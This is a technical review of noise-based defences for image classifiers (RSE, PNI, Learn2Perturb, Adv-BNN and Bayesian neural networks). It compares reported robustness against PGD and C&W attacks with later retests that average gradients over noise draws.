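Liu and colleagues tested RSE with an attack by Carlini and Wagner, known as C&W, which looks for the altered picture x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · g(x′)

The first term is the squared L2 size of the change. The function g is the true class's lead over its nearest rival, or zero if it has lost the lead. A larger c makes the attacker care more about fooling the network and less about keeping the change small. They adjusted the attack to take RSE's randomness into account. On CIFAR-10, where the undefended VGG16 network classified 92% of clean pictures correctly, the accuracies under attack were:

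| Defence | c = 0.01 | c = 0.03 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSE | 90.0% | 86.1% | 67.2% | 34.8% |
| Modified ReLU units and noisy training pictures | 75.1% | 47.9% | 20.7% | 13.5% |
| Defensive distillation (training on another network's outputs) | 49.9% | 17.7% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 27.0% | 9.8% | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| None | 30.4% | 8.9% | 3.6% | 2.2% |

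These figures are not comparable with robust accuracy at 8/255, because C&W has no fixed limit on how much it can change the image. The adversarial training in the table also uses FGSM, which Mądry and colleagues had already found to give no protection against PGD when the perturbation budget is large. Liu and colleagues compared RSE with PGD adversarial training separately. Adversarial training did slightly better, but they objected that it took about ten times as long to train. At that point, the case for fixed noise was that it gave nearly the same protection with much less training time.

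They also tested parts of the method separately. Adding noise only at test time, to a network trained without it, reduced accuracy to about 20% before any attack. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found the same problem in one network, where increasing the test-time noise to just σ = 0.02 reduced predictions to random guessing. Training with noise allowed σ = 0.07, which improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy.

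Using noise only during training gave lower accuracy than full RSE under weak attacks. Averaging 50 predictions gave accuracy about 8 points higher than a single prediction when the attack strength c was below 0.4, but lower accuracy when c exceeded 1. Liu and colleagues suggest that at that strength most noisy versions of the network are wrong, so their average is wrong too, whereas a single run is sometimes right by luck.

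RSE looked weaker than adversarial training under PGD attack. In *Parametric Noise Injection*, Rakin, He and Fan (2018) list its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 as 40%, against 46.1% for PGD adversarial training, with clean accuracies of 87.5% and 87%. The networks differed in design, so the six-point gap is approximate. In their review, Li and colleagues, who include two of RSE's designers, Cheng and Hsieh, concede that RSE "sacrifices a non-negligible amount of accuracy" on clean pictures. They also report that Adv-BNN does significantly better than RSE.

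### Learning the size of the noise without a posterior

A BNN differs from RSE in two ways: it learns how much noise to use, and it does so by approximating a Bayesian posterior. Parametric Noise Injection (PNI) learns the amount of noise without any prior or posterior, so it helps to show which of the two matters. In its standard form, it changes each weight v to

v + α · η

where η is random noise with the same standard deviation as the weights in that layer. The coefficient α controls the size of the noise. There is one α per layer, and the network learns it by gradient descent along with the weights.

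Rakin and colleagues first tried this with ordinary training on ResNet-20, a small 20-layer network. Every α fell from its starting value of 0.25 to below 0.01, and accuracy under PGD was 0%. The expansion above suggests that this happened because noise adds (σ²/2) · Tr(H) to the loss, so training can lower the loss by reducing the noise where the total curvature is positive. The same applies to a BNN, but the KL term in the ELBO counteracts it, because log(s₀/σ) grows without limit as σ approaches zero.

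PNI has no such term and relies on adversarial training to keep the noise from shrinking to zero. Its loss gives equal weight to clean and attacked pictures. After training, α was between 0.05 and 0.77 in the first five layers and at most 0.033 in the rest. Against seven-step PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, PNI classified 45.9% of pictures correctly, compared with 39.1% for adversarial training without noise. Clean accuracy also rose, from 83.8% to 84.9%. PNI did better on all seven network sizes tested, by 1.4 to 7.7 points.

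The gain depended on keeping the noise on at test time. When Rakin and colleagues switched it off, accuracy under PGD fell to 31.5%, well below that of the network that had never had noise. The same happened on six of the seven network sizes. More robust weights therefore can't fully explain PNI's gain. Either the noisy predictions were harder to change, or the noise was making the attacker's gradients unreliable.

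Rakin and colleagues argued that PNI's robustness did not come from gradient masking, because PNI showed none of the five warning signs listed in *Obfuscated Gradients*, such as FGSM doing better than PGD. Its accuracy also stopped falling after about 40 attack steps and was still above that of plain adversarial training at 100 steps. They reasoned that if the robustness came from bad gradients in single noise draws, enough steps should eventually have broken the defence.

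One of their own experiments suggests the opposite. They trained another network on attacks computed with the noise switched off, so that the noise could not interfere with them. This time α shrank to nearly zero in every layer but one, where it grew to 5.9, and accuracy under PGD was only 18.1%. They suspected that exploding gradients had caused the large value. The near-zero values in the other layers fit the idea that PNI learns to use noise mainly because noise disrupts the training attack.

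### Retesting learned noise with averaged gradients

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, ran the test that PNI's designers had not. They trained ResNet-50 networks with adversarial training on 100 ImageNet classes, then attacked them with ten-step PGD, first using one noise draw per step and then averaging the gradient over 25 draws. The results at a budget of 4/255 were:

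| Network | Clean | PGD, one draw | PGD, 25 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.1% | 50.9% | not applicable |
| PNI, one α per layer | 82.0% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| PNI, one α per weight | 79.8% | 63.4% | 48.0% |
| PNI on layer outputs, one α per layer | 82.1% | 55.1% | 42.6% |

PNI seemed to raise accuracy by up to 12 points when the attack used one noise draw per step, but every version did worse than the network without noise when the attack averaged gradients over several draws. The same reversal appeared at a perturbation limit of 2/255, and also in DeiT-S, a transformer network, on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. DeiT-S had an accuracy of 27.2% without noise. With PNI, its accuracy was 31.1% under plain PGD and 25.9% under PGD averaged over five draws.

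Popovic and colleagues conclude that gradient masking accounts for most of PNI's reported benefit, and that passing the five-sign checklist does not rule out masking. *Obfuscated Gradients* had itself warned that the list might be incomplete.

PNI raised clean accuracy by up to 4 points, so part of its loss under attack may reflect the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Noise could cause this shift if it weakened the attacks used in training, because the network would then learn from easier images. But ordinary adversarial training can make the same trade by using a smaller perturbation budget, so this does not give noise an advantage.

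Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Learn2Perturb*, had a different complaint about PNI. They observed that its noise tends towards zero even with adversarial training, and they designed a method to stop this. Learn2Perturb adds noise to the output of each convolution, with a separately learned size θ for every element. It alternates between updating the weights with the noise sizes held fixed and updating the noise sizes with the weights held fixed. A minimum value keeps θ from reaching zero, and an extra term in the loss rewards larger noise:

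−γ · √θ / τ

Here γ sets the strength of the reward, and τ grows slowly over the course of training, so the reward fades.

Learn2Perturb's reward for noise does part of the job of the KL term in a BNN, since both strongly penalise very small noise. The KL term also penalises noise that exceeds the width of the prior, and Bayes' rule sets its strength relative to the data. The reward always favours more noise, and the designer chooses its strength and how quickly it fades. If learned noise sizes were enough by themselves, a method like Learn2Perturb should protect as well as a BNN trained under the same attacks.

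Jeddi and colleagues report that Learn2Perturb makes networks 4–7% more robust to FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. However, Popovic and colleagues list Learn2Perturb and weight-covariance alignment, a noise-injection method from 2021, among the defences that use the five-sign checklist to rule out gradient masking. They retested only PNI, which had passed the same checklist but lost its whole advantage under averaged gradients. This does not show that the other two defences fail, but it does mean that the checklist is not good evidence for them.

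### Does a network lose protection as it learns to ignore noise?

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) raises a more general objection to fixed noise. It examines defences that randomly change the picture before it reaches the network. To preserve accuracy, designers train the network on randomly changed pictures so that it becomes invariant to the changes, meaning that it gives the same label with and without them. But a perfectly invariant network behaves as if the random changes were not there, so they can't protect it.

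They illustrate this with a single number x instead of a picture. The label y is 1 or −1, and x follows a bell curve with mean y and standard deviation 1. Without a defence, the best rule is to predict the sign of x. The defence adds a random number θ with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, which both blurs x and shifts it. Retraining moves the decision boundary to 1 to correct for the shift, and a majority vote over many draws removes the blur. For an attacker who can move x by 0.5, and with σ = 1, their formulas give:

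| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, no retraining | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise and retraining | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, retraining and majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness only on inputs that the classifier got right before the attack (last column). By this measure, noise helps at first, but the benefit disappears as the classifier learns to ignore it. They prove that in this setting, more invariance to the noise always means less protection. Noise never improves robust accuracy, the usual measure (middle column). It lowers accuracy under attack from 69.1% to 60.9%, and retraining and voting only recover what was lost. This supports their view that the apparent robustness comes from errors that the defence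 itself introduces.

They found the same pattern with real pictures, using ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. One defence, BaRT, applied up to six random transformations to each picture. Fine-tuning on transformed pictures raised accuracy above 90%, but attacks then succeeded nearly 100% of the time. When they added random noise of σ = 0.3 or more to the pixels, attacks aimed at a particular wrong label almost never worked before fine-tuning but worked much more often afterwards.

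Gao and colleagues also found that many random defences had so little randomness that attackers did not need to average gradients. They attacked five defences using one random draw per step, with more or smaller steps where necessary, and succeeded on at least 96% of pictures against each. Stochastic activation pruning failed completely after 500 gradient computations, compared with the 5,000 used in the earlier attack. PGD already averages out moderate noise over many small steps, but averaging at each step helped when the noise was stronger. On ImageNet pictures with pixel noise of σ = 0.5, an attack with 100 steps and ten draws per step succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw each.

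RSE partly fits the description, because its training teaches the network to give the right label despite the noise, and it then averages over draws to make the prediction stable. But RSE also adds noise inside the network, which the proof does not cover. Its defenders can also reasonably reply that voting brings back the original classifier in the one-number example because that classifier was already the best possible. In a deep network, training with noise changes the weights, so the averaged network may be smoother than one trained without noise. Gao and colleagues accept one defence of this kind, randomised smoothing, as a way to certify predictions.

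If that reply is right, RSE's protection comes from the averaged function and does not depend on the attacker being unable to predict the noise. It should survive the fixed-seed test of Lucas and colleagues, who advise designers to avoid randomness wherever they can. PNI's accuracy drops when the noise is turned off, but this is only weak evidence against the reply, because removing noise from a network differs from averaging over it.

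In a separate article, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) say that random pre-processing hampers black-box attacks, but they found no evidence that it works against white-box attackers. They suggest using randomness to choose between independent ways of solving a task, such as recognising a spoken keyword from different frequency bands, so that an attack on one does not carry over to the others. Noise around a single set of weights is unlikely to provide that independence, because every draw gives a slightly altered copy of the same network.

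## The case for learning the noise under attack

RSE adds noise of a hand-set size, and PNI in its standard form learns one noise size per layer. Adv-BNN, which Liu and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2019, learns a separate noise size for every weight while the network trains on attacked images. They reported that its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, at a perturbation budget of 0.035, was 14 percentage points higher than that of either adversarial training or RSE. Zimmermann retested it later that year and found no clear lead on the one dataset he examined. Two other groups later found smaller leads than Liu and colleagues had reported.

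### Why fit the noise to attacked pictures?

The same amount of noise does more harm in some weights than in others. Suppose a unit has two weighted inputs, one usually near 10 and the other usually near 0.1. A random change of 0.05 to each weight shifts the output by 0.5 through the large input and by only 0.005 through the small one. If both weights must have the same noise, it has to be small enough for the weight on the large input, so it has almost no effect through the other.

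The ELBO sets the noise for each weight separately. Let h be the curvature of the average loss with respect to one weight, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weight moves away from its best value. With N training pictures, noise of standard deviation σ adds about Nhσ²/2 to the total loss. The KL penalty contributes −log σ + σ²/(2s₀²), where s₀ is the prior's standard deviation. The sum is smallest when

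1/σ² = 1/s₀² + N·h

A weight with no effect on the loss has curvature h = 0 and keeps all the noise of the prior. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures, Adv-BNN uses a prior standard deviation of 0.05, so a curvature of just 0.024 halves the noise to 0.025. In Adv-BNN, h is the curvature on attacked pictures, so a weight that hardly matters on clean pictures but matters a lot under attack ends up with little noise. The formula assumes that the loss is roughly a parabola in each weight and that the weights do not interact.

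Liu and colleagues also argue that adversarial training has a weakness that randomness might repair. If the loss is nearly linear within the budget, as FGSM assumes, the worst-case loss on a picture x is

ℓ(x) + ε · Σ |∂ℓ/∂xⱼ|

where the sum runs over all pixel values. Adversarial training therefore penalises steep slopes, but only at the training pictures. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the slopes remain very large on CIFAR-10's test pictures. They hoped that random weights would help, because the designers of RSE had linked randomness to smaller slopes.

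That link is weak because the RSE derivation confuses slope with curvature. The KL penalty is a better reason to hope that learning the noise will help. It penalises precisely set weights, which leaves less room to memorise individual training pictures and the attacks on them. However, Liu and colleagues do not report the slopes of Adv-BNN on test pictures, so their experiments show whether accuracy improved but not whether reduced memorisation was the cause.

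### How Adv-BNN trains

Adv-BNN looks for the means and standard deviations that maximise

Σᵢ min over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of E[ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ + δᵢ, w) ] − KL( q(w) ‖ p(w) ), with w drawn from q

This is the ELBO with every training picture moved to the worst point within the budget. The attacker has to choose one change δᵢ that works against the whole distribution of weights. (It is a separate question whether q still approximates a Bayesian posterior.) For each batch of pictures, training goes through four steps:

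1. Attack the pictures with ten steps of PGD, using a fresh draw of the weights at each step. The budget is 8/256, or about 0.031, on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on the ImageNet subset.
2. Draw new noise and form each weight as w = μ + exp(s) · noise. The network stores s, the logarithm of the standard deviation, so that the deviation itself is always positive.
3. Run the attacked pictures through the network with these weights, compute the cross-entropy loss, and add the KL penalty multiplied by α/N.
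4. Compute the gradients and update μ and s for every weight.

The penalty adds (α/N) · (σ²/s₀² − 1) to the gradient for s. This term is negative when the noise is smaller than the prior's, so gradient descent makes the noise larger.

To see what the penalty charges, take a weight with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05, under a prior with standard deviation 0.1:

log(0.1/0.05) + (0.05² + 0.1²)/(2 · 0.1²) − ½ = 0.693 + 0.625 − 0.5 ≈ 0.82

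Halving the noise adds 0.32 to the penalty, and moving the mean one prior standard deviation away from zero adds the other 0.50.

Ten million weights with a penalty of 0.82 each would add 8.2 million to the total loss, or 164 for each of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10. A network that guesses evenly among ten classes has a cross-entropy loss of only 2.3 per picture. A large network can therefore move only a small share of its weights this far from the prior before the penalty exceeds the cross-entropy loss.

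Liu and colleagues found that the full penalty can be too strong for a small dataset or a large model, so they scaled it by a factor α, using α = 1 on CIFAR-10 and α = 1/50 on their other two datasets. The factor changes N·h to N·h/α in the formula for σ, so α = 1/50 has the same effect as counting every training picture 50 times, and the network learns less noise.

Adv-BNN's noise is only partly learned. The data determine which weights get more noise, but the designer influences the overall level through s₀ and α. RSE also has two numbers set by hand. Liu and colleagues say the results are not sensitive to s₀, and that a smaller α can recover clean accuracy.

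### The reported gains

Liu and colleagues compared Adv-BNN with PGD adversarial training on three datasets. They used a VGG network for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-143, a subset of ImageNet with 143 classes and 18,073 training images. For STL-10, which has ten classes and only 5,000 training images, they used a smaller network. The attack was 20-step PGD with one draw of the weights per step. The middle budget below is 0.035 for CIFAR-10 and STL-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet-143, and the large budget is twice that.

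| Dataset | Defence | Clean | Middle budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 80.3% | 31.1% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adv-BNN | 79.7% | 45.4% | 18.6% |
| STL-10 | Adversarial training | 63.2% | 27.4% | 7.0% |
| STL-10 | Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet-143 | Adversarial training | 48.7% | 23.0% | 7.5% |
| ImageNet-143 | Adv-BNN | 47.3% | 39.3% | 24.6% |

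Adv-BNN led by 10 to 16 points at the middle budget and lost 0.6 to 3.3 points of clean accuracy. Its lead was largest on ImageNet-143, which has only about 126 training images per class. That fits the idea that adversarial training generalises poorly, though STL-10 also has few images and had the smallest lead.

Liu and colleagues, who designed Adv-BNN, also trained a BNN only on clean images and found it no more robust than an undefended network. They conclude that a BNN "has no defense functionality" without adversarial training.

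The comparison with RSE did not include a control RSE network trained on adversarial images, which would have shown how much of the 14-point lead came from the learned noise and how much from adversarial training.

Learning the noise seems to require only modest extra resources. Adv-BNN has twice as many parameters as an ordinary network, and Liu and colleagues say that it takes little longer to train than ordinary adversarial training. On ImageNet-143, averaging 10 to 20 draws per prediction was enough for both clean and attacked images.

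Liu and colleagues also ran transfer tests between five models. They divided the accuracy that model B lost on adversarial images made on model A by the accuracy that B lost on images made on B itself. This ratio was about 0.85 in both directions between the undefended network and the plain BNN, so the BNN evidently had much the same weaknesses as the undefended network despite its learned weight noise. Between Adv-BNN, RSE and adversarial training, the ratio was about 0.5 to 0.6. Jeddi and colleagues' published figures for an 18-layer residual network give a similar ratio of 0.57 for images made on an adversarially trained network and tested on Adv-BNN.

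A ratio above 1 would be a sign of gradient masking. Adv-BNN passed this test, but the test cannot detect a direct attack that is only somewhat too weak. If adversarial images made on another model lower Adv-BNN's accuracy by 17 points and a weak direct attack lowers it by 34, the ratio is 0.5. Adv-BNN would then pass even if a stronger direct attack would have lowered its accuracy by 42 points.

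### Zimmermann's retest

Liu and colleagues considered whether one draw of the weights per step makes the attack too weak. They argued that the noise in the gradients cancels out over many steps, and raised the number of steps from 20 to as many as 1,000. Accuracy barely changed after the first 20 steps.

This check can mislead because an attack can stop improving well before it has used the full budget. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, each pixel can move up to four steps either way. In the earlier example of a noisy slope, a single draw moves the pixel in the harmful direction with probability 0.62 and back with probability 0.38, and the projection stops it at the limits. After many steps, its average change settles at 63% of the budget. Averaging over ten draws raises this to 94%. Smaller steps of 0.5/255 reach about 90% with a single draw, because each wrong move undoes less.

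Zimmermann tested this on STL-10 with the Adv-BNN model released by Liu and colleagues. He ran 150-step attacks, found that more steps did not help, and averaged 40 draws for each prediction. With one draw per attack step, he reproduced the published accuracies exactly. He then averaged the gradients over several draws at each step. He also tuned ordinary adversarial training to get a stronger baseline, and trained a new Adv-BNN on images from the averaged attack.

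| Network | Clean | 0.035, one draw | 0.035, averaged | 0.07, one draw | 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, retuned | 53.9% | 30.6% | not applicable | 10.8% | not applicable |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, trained on the averaged attack | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

Under the averaged attack, Adv-BNN lost its lead over the retuned baseline. The two were level at 0.035, and Adv-BNN was 2.2 points behind at 0.07. Zimmermann found "no strong evidence" that adversarially trained BNNs are more robust than their ordinary counterparts.

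Retraining on the stronger attack put Adv-BNN slightly ahead again, by 0.6 points at a budget of 0.035 and 2.6 points at 0.07. Zimmermann suggested that this small advantage might come from the choice of settings. He reported no significance test, but if he used all 8,000 test pictures, the standard error of the difference between two networks is about 0.7 points at 0.035 and 0.5 at 0.07. The 0.6-point lead could therefore easily be chance. The 2.6-point lead is too large to be explained by the choice of test pictures, but training again from a different random start might give a different result.

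The comparison also depends on clean accuracy. Zimmermann's retuned baseline gained 3.2 points over the original baseline at 0.035 and 3.8 points at 0.07, but its clean accuracy fell from 63.2% to 53.9%. The released Adv-BNN matched the retuned baseline's robustness at 0.035 with a clean accuracy of 59.9%. A fairer comparison would use an adversarially trained network with the same clean accuracy as Adv-BNN. Linear interpolation between the two baselines suggests that such a network would get about 28.5% at 0.035 and 8.3% at 0.07, against 30.3% and 8.6% for Adv-BNN. Adv-BNN would then lead by up to about 2 points, although the real trade-off may not be linear.

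Retraining also removes much of the computational advantage. Ordinary adversarial training with ten attack steps and the original Adv-BNN both need 11 gradient computations for each weight update. If the training attack averages over ten draws at each step, the number rises to 101. Zimmermann does not state how many draws his attack used.

His retest covers one dataset, with the smallest of the three networks. He could not test CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-143 because of problems in the published code. He is also the sole author and reports one result per network. Liu and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

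### Later tests on CIFAR-10

Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk*, filled part of this gap. They used Adv-BNN as a baseline for a new method of their own and attacked it with 20-step PGD, averaging gradients over ten draws at each step. On STL-10, it kept 31.4% accuracy at 0.035 and 9.1% at 0.07, within about a point of Zimmermann's figures. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

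| Budget | Adversarial training | Adv-BNN, one draw | Adv-BNN, ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 58.3% | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| 0.035 | 31.1% | 45.4% | 37.7% |
| 0.055 | 15.5% | 26.9% | 16.3% |
| 0.07 | 10.3% | 18.6% | 8.1% |

Adv-BNN's 14-point lead at 0.035 shrinks to 6.6 points. The lead nearly disappears at 0.055, and Adv-BNN is behind at 0.07. Doan and colleagues call the improvement over adversarial training "slight".

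The remaining lead may still be too generous, because their accuracies for adversarial training are identical to those Liu and colleagues published, and nobody had retuned that baseline. The baseline also looks weak beside other results. Interpolating between its accuracies at 0.015 and 0.035 suggests about 36% at the standard budget of 8/255, whereas the wide network of Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8%. The same interpolation gives Adv-BNN about 42% under ten draws. Using a larger ordinary network can apparently raise accuracy more than learned noise did for the VGG network.

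Jeddi and colleagues trained Adv-BNN with an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and got a more favourable result. Under seven-step PGD at 8/255, Adv-BNN kept 53.6% accuracy, against 43.9% for adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 82.2% against 85.5%. In a separate test, they averaged gradients over 80 draws per step, and Adv-BNN still kept 51.2%. If that test used the same network, Adv-BNN's lead fell only from 9.7 points to 7.3.

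The attack took only seven steps, though 80 draws per step should give nearly the right direction each time. PNI lost less than a point in the same test, but far more when Popovic and colleagues retested it with averaging. PNI's noise tends to shrink during training, and averaging helps an attacker little against a network with little noise. This explains Adv-BNN's small loss less well, because its penalty keeps its noise up. The result may differ from the VGG result because of the residual network or the shorter attack.

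The advantage was also less stable on smaller networks. With a 20-layer residual network, Adv-BNN had 45.0% accuracy under PGD, compared with 39.1% for adversarial training, but its clean accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 83.8%. Making the layers 1.5 times as wide reduced Adv-BNN's accuracy under PGD to 28.1%, while making them twice as wide raised it to 53.5%. Jeddi and colleagues conclude that a BNN needs careful design for each architecture. One possible reason is that the total KL penalty depends on the number of weights, so an α that works well for one network may not suit another.

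Their experiments with the C&W attack give a clear example of false robustness. They let the attack's constant c rise as high as ten billion, which in effect removes the limit on how much the picture can change. Any classifier should then fail on every picture. The adversarially trained network did, but Adv-BNN still classified 78.9% of them correctly.

The standard C&W attack stops as soon as the wrong class has a tiny lead. The next draw of the weights shifts the boundary between the classes slightly, which often restores the picture's correct label. C&W has a confidence setting that requires a larger lead. When Jeddi and colleagues raised it from 0 to 5, Adv-BNN's accuracy fell to 16.0%. The accuracy at 0 measured how often a new draw undid a marginal attack, and an attacker can prevent that by pushing the picture a little further past the boundary.

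Later papers do not always add new evidence. For example, *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (2020) compares its method with Adv-BNN but takes the 53.6% it lists for Adv-BNN from Jeddi and colleagues.

All three groups that used a stronger attack on Adv-BNN averaged its gradients. None attacked the loss of the averaged prediction, which Feng and colleagues recommend as the stronger choice, so Adv-BNN's true robust accuracy could be lower than any of these figures. None ran AutoAttack on it either, though AutoAttack might not have found more adversarial examples. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) tested AutoAttack on networks that transform each picture at random. AutoAttack did far less damage than a simpler attack with averaged gradients, even when AutoAttack's own gradients were averaged over ten draws,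 and its mode for random defences did worse than its standard mode.

### Does the noise need to fit the data?

None of these comparisons separates learned noise from fixed noise, because the baseline is always a network with no noise at all. An experiment that Jeddi and colleagues ran on Learn2Perturb, their own non-Bayesian method, comes closer. In its normal form, both the classification loss and the reward for larger noise influence the noise sizes. In a variant called Learn2Perturb-R, only the reward does. The noise then grows by a rule that ignores the data, although the weights still learn from clean and attacked pictures with the noise switched on. Their results on CIFAR-10, under seven-step PGD at 8/255, were:

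| Network | Adversarial training | Noise sizes ignore the data | Noise sizes fit the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 layers | 39.1% | 50.2% | 51.1% |
| 56 layers | 40.1% | 53.3% | 54.8% |
| 18 layers, wider | 43.9% | 53.3% | 56.1% |

Most of the apparent gain came from fixed noise. Learning the noise sizes added 1 to 3 points under attack and 2 to 3 points on clean pictures. The accuracies under attack may be too high, because the attack did not average its gradients and extra noise in either version could have weakened it. The experiment also did not directly test a BNN, whose noise is in the weights and whose KL penalty comes from Bayes' rule. But the result makes the missing control for Adv-BNN more important. If fixed noise trained under attack gets most of the same benefit, Adv-BNN's lead over adversarial training, whatever its true size, is not evidence that the noise had to be learned.

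## The case that a Bayesian posterior is robust by itself

Liu and colleagues found that a BNN trained only on clean images was no more robust than an undefended network, but they used a mean-field approximation, so the result did not show how the exact posterior would behave. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argue that under ideal conditions the exact posterior defeats every gradient-based attack without adversarial training. The same six researchers give a stricter proof for a special case in Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*. They accept that each network drawn from the posterior may be easy to fool, but claim that the weaknesses of different draws point in opposite directions and cancel in the average.

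### Why the averaged gradient would vanish

Most arrangements of pixel values look like static, so realistic pictures fill only a small part of the space of all possible images. The theory treats that part as a smooth surface, called the data manifold, with fewer dimensions than the space around it. An attacker can move a picture along this surface, towards other realistic pictures, or at right angles to it, towards images unlike the training data.

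If a network has zero loss at every point on the surface where the data lie, the loss is constant along that surface, so any remaining gradient must be at right angles to it. If the data filled the whole space, there would be no such directions, and a gradient attack would have no gradient to follow. Carbone and colleagues conclude that gradient attacks can succeed only where the surface has fewer dimensions than the space. They add that a network may still be safe at many points of such a surface.

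The next step pairs each vulnerable network with a mirror image. If a network's output has slope v at right angles to the surface at some picture, we can add a function that is zero everywhere on the surface but has slope −2v at that picture. The sum fits the data equally well and has slope −v there. A large enough network can represent this sum, so for every network that one push would fool, there is another that the same push would make more confident.

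Carbone and colleagues then argue that the two networks have the same posterior probability, because they fit the data equally well and the prior favours neither. This step has a gap, because many settings of the weights might produce slope v and only a few slope −v, and the average would then not be zero. Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge that the slopes cancel only if v and −v are equally probable, and they describe the earlier argument as a conjecture.

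Their proof uses Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions, in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint bell curve. A kernel K(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. If every weight has an independent normal prior of suitable width, a BNN turns into a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide. After training, the average output at x has the form

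m(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where the xᵢ are the training inputs and the numbers aᵢ do not depend on x. Take a kernel that depends only on the dot product, K(x, x′) = g(x·x′), and let v be a direction at right angles to the surface. The slope of the average output in that direction is

v·∇m(x) = Σ aᵢ g′(x·xᵢ) (v·xᵢ) = 0

The sum is zero because the theorem also assumes that the surface is a flat subspace, which makes v·xᵢ zero for every training input. The kernel of a fully connected network also depends on the lengths of x and x′. This adds a term containing v·x, which is zero for the same reason.

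The result holds for any number of training points and for classification as well as regression, but it concerns only the slope averaged over posterior draws. The slope in direction v has zero covariance with the function's value anywhere on the surface, so the data carry no information about this slope, and its spread is the same as under the prior. An attacker who knew the next draw could therefore still exploit that draw's slope.

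### An example with two inputs

Suppose a classifier computes f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and chooses its label from the sign of f. The training data determine w₁, which we take to be exactly 1. But x₂ is always 0 in these data, so w₂ never affects the fit, and its posterior is the same as its prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

At x = (0.2, 0), every draw gives f = 0.2 and the positive label. If an attacker raises x₂ by 0.3, f becomes 0.2 + 0.3w₂, which is negative in the 25% of draws where w₂ is below −0.67. Lowering x₂ by 0.3 fools a different 25%, so about half of the sampled networks are vulnerable to one change or the other. But the effects on f cancel across draws, as the theorem describes, so the average of f is still 0.2 after either change and the averaged prediction keeps the positive label.

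If the attacker instead lowers x₁ by 0.3, f becomes −0.1 in every draw and the label flips. Posterior averaging gives no protection because w₁ is the same in every draw. Under the theory, this is not a failure, since (−0.1, 0) lies on the data surface and belongs to the other class. But the change is within the attacker's budget, so it would count as a failure in the usual test of robust accuracy.

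Ordinary training with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, resists the push in x₂ equally well. It sets w₂ to 0, because any other value would increase the penalty without improving the fit to the data. The classifier then ignores x₂ and needs only one pass. The example therefore gives no reason to prefer a Bayesian posterior to regularisation.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) proves the same point for real networks. If an input is zero in all of the training data, the posterior for its first-layer weights is the same as the prior. Training with weight decay instead aims to find the most probable setting of the weights, in which those first-layer weights are zero. The two methods give the same average output in a linear model, but in a ReLU network the BNN does worse because its averaged prediction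 changes when the unused input changes, unlike the prediction of the network with weight decay.

Unused inputs cause trouble even in the linear example if there are many of them. With 100 unused inputs, each with its own random weight, an attacker who knew the draw would typically need to change each by only 0.0025 to flip the label. Averaging over a BNN's draws prevents this, but if the attacker instead changes every unused input by 0.3 in an arbitrary direction, 47% of draws give the wrong label. If we convert f into a probability as in the earlier two-class example, the average probability of the true class falls from 0.55 to about 0.52. A prediction averaged over 100 draws would then be wrong roughly a quarter of the time because of sampling error. This attack uses no gradients, and weight decay would have prevented the problem.

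Izmailov and colleagues saw this effect in networks sampled with HMC. On MNIST, the weights along directions in which the training digits hardly vary had almost exactly their prior distribution, and noise in those directions lowered the BNN's accuracy but not that of a network with weight decay. On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, a BNN scored 44% and a network with weight decay scored 69%, although the BNN was more than 5 percentage points better on clean images. These experiments show that disagreement between draws away from the data can lower accuracy, but they do not measure robust accuracy, because the corruptions are much larger than adversarial changes and were not optimised to fool the network.

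### How realistic are the assumptions?

The proof requires the surface to be flat and to contain the all-zero input. If x₂ were always 1 in the example, and the correct rule were f = x₁ + 0.5, the network would learn w₂ = 0.5, and the average slope in x₂ would not be zero. Subtracting the average picture from every input fixes this. Curvature is harder to remove. If the data lie on the curve x₂ = x₁², x₂ varies in the training data, so the data determine w₂ and its average can take any value. Bortolussi and colleagues reply that in many kernels only nearby training points affect a prediction, and a smooth surface is nearly flat close up. That makes approximate cancellation plausible, but they do not bound the error.

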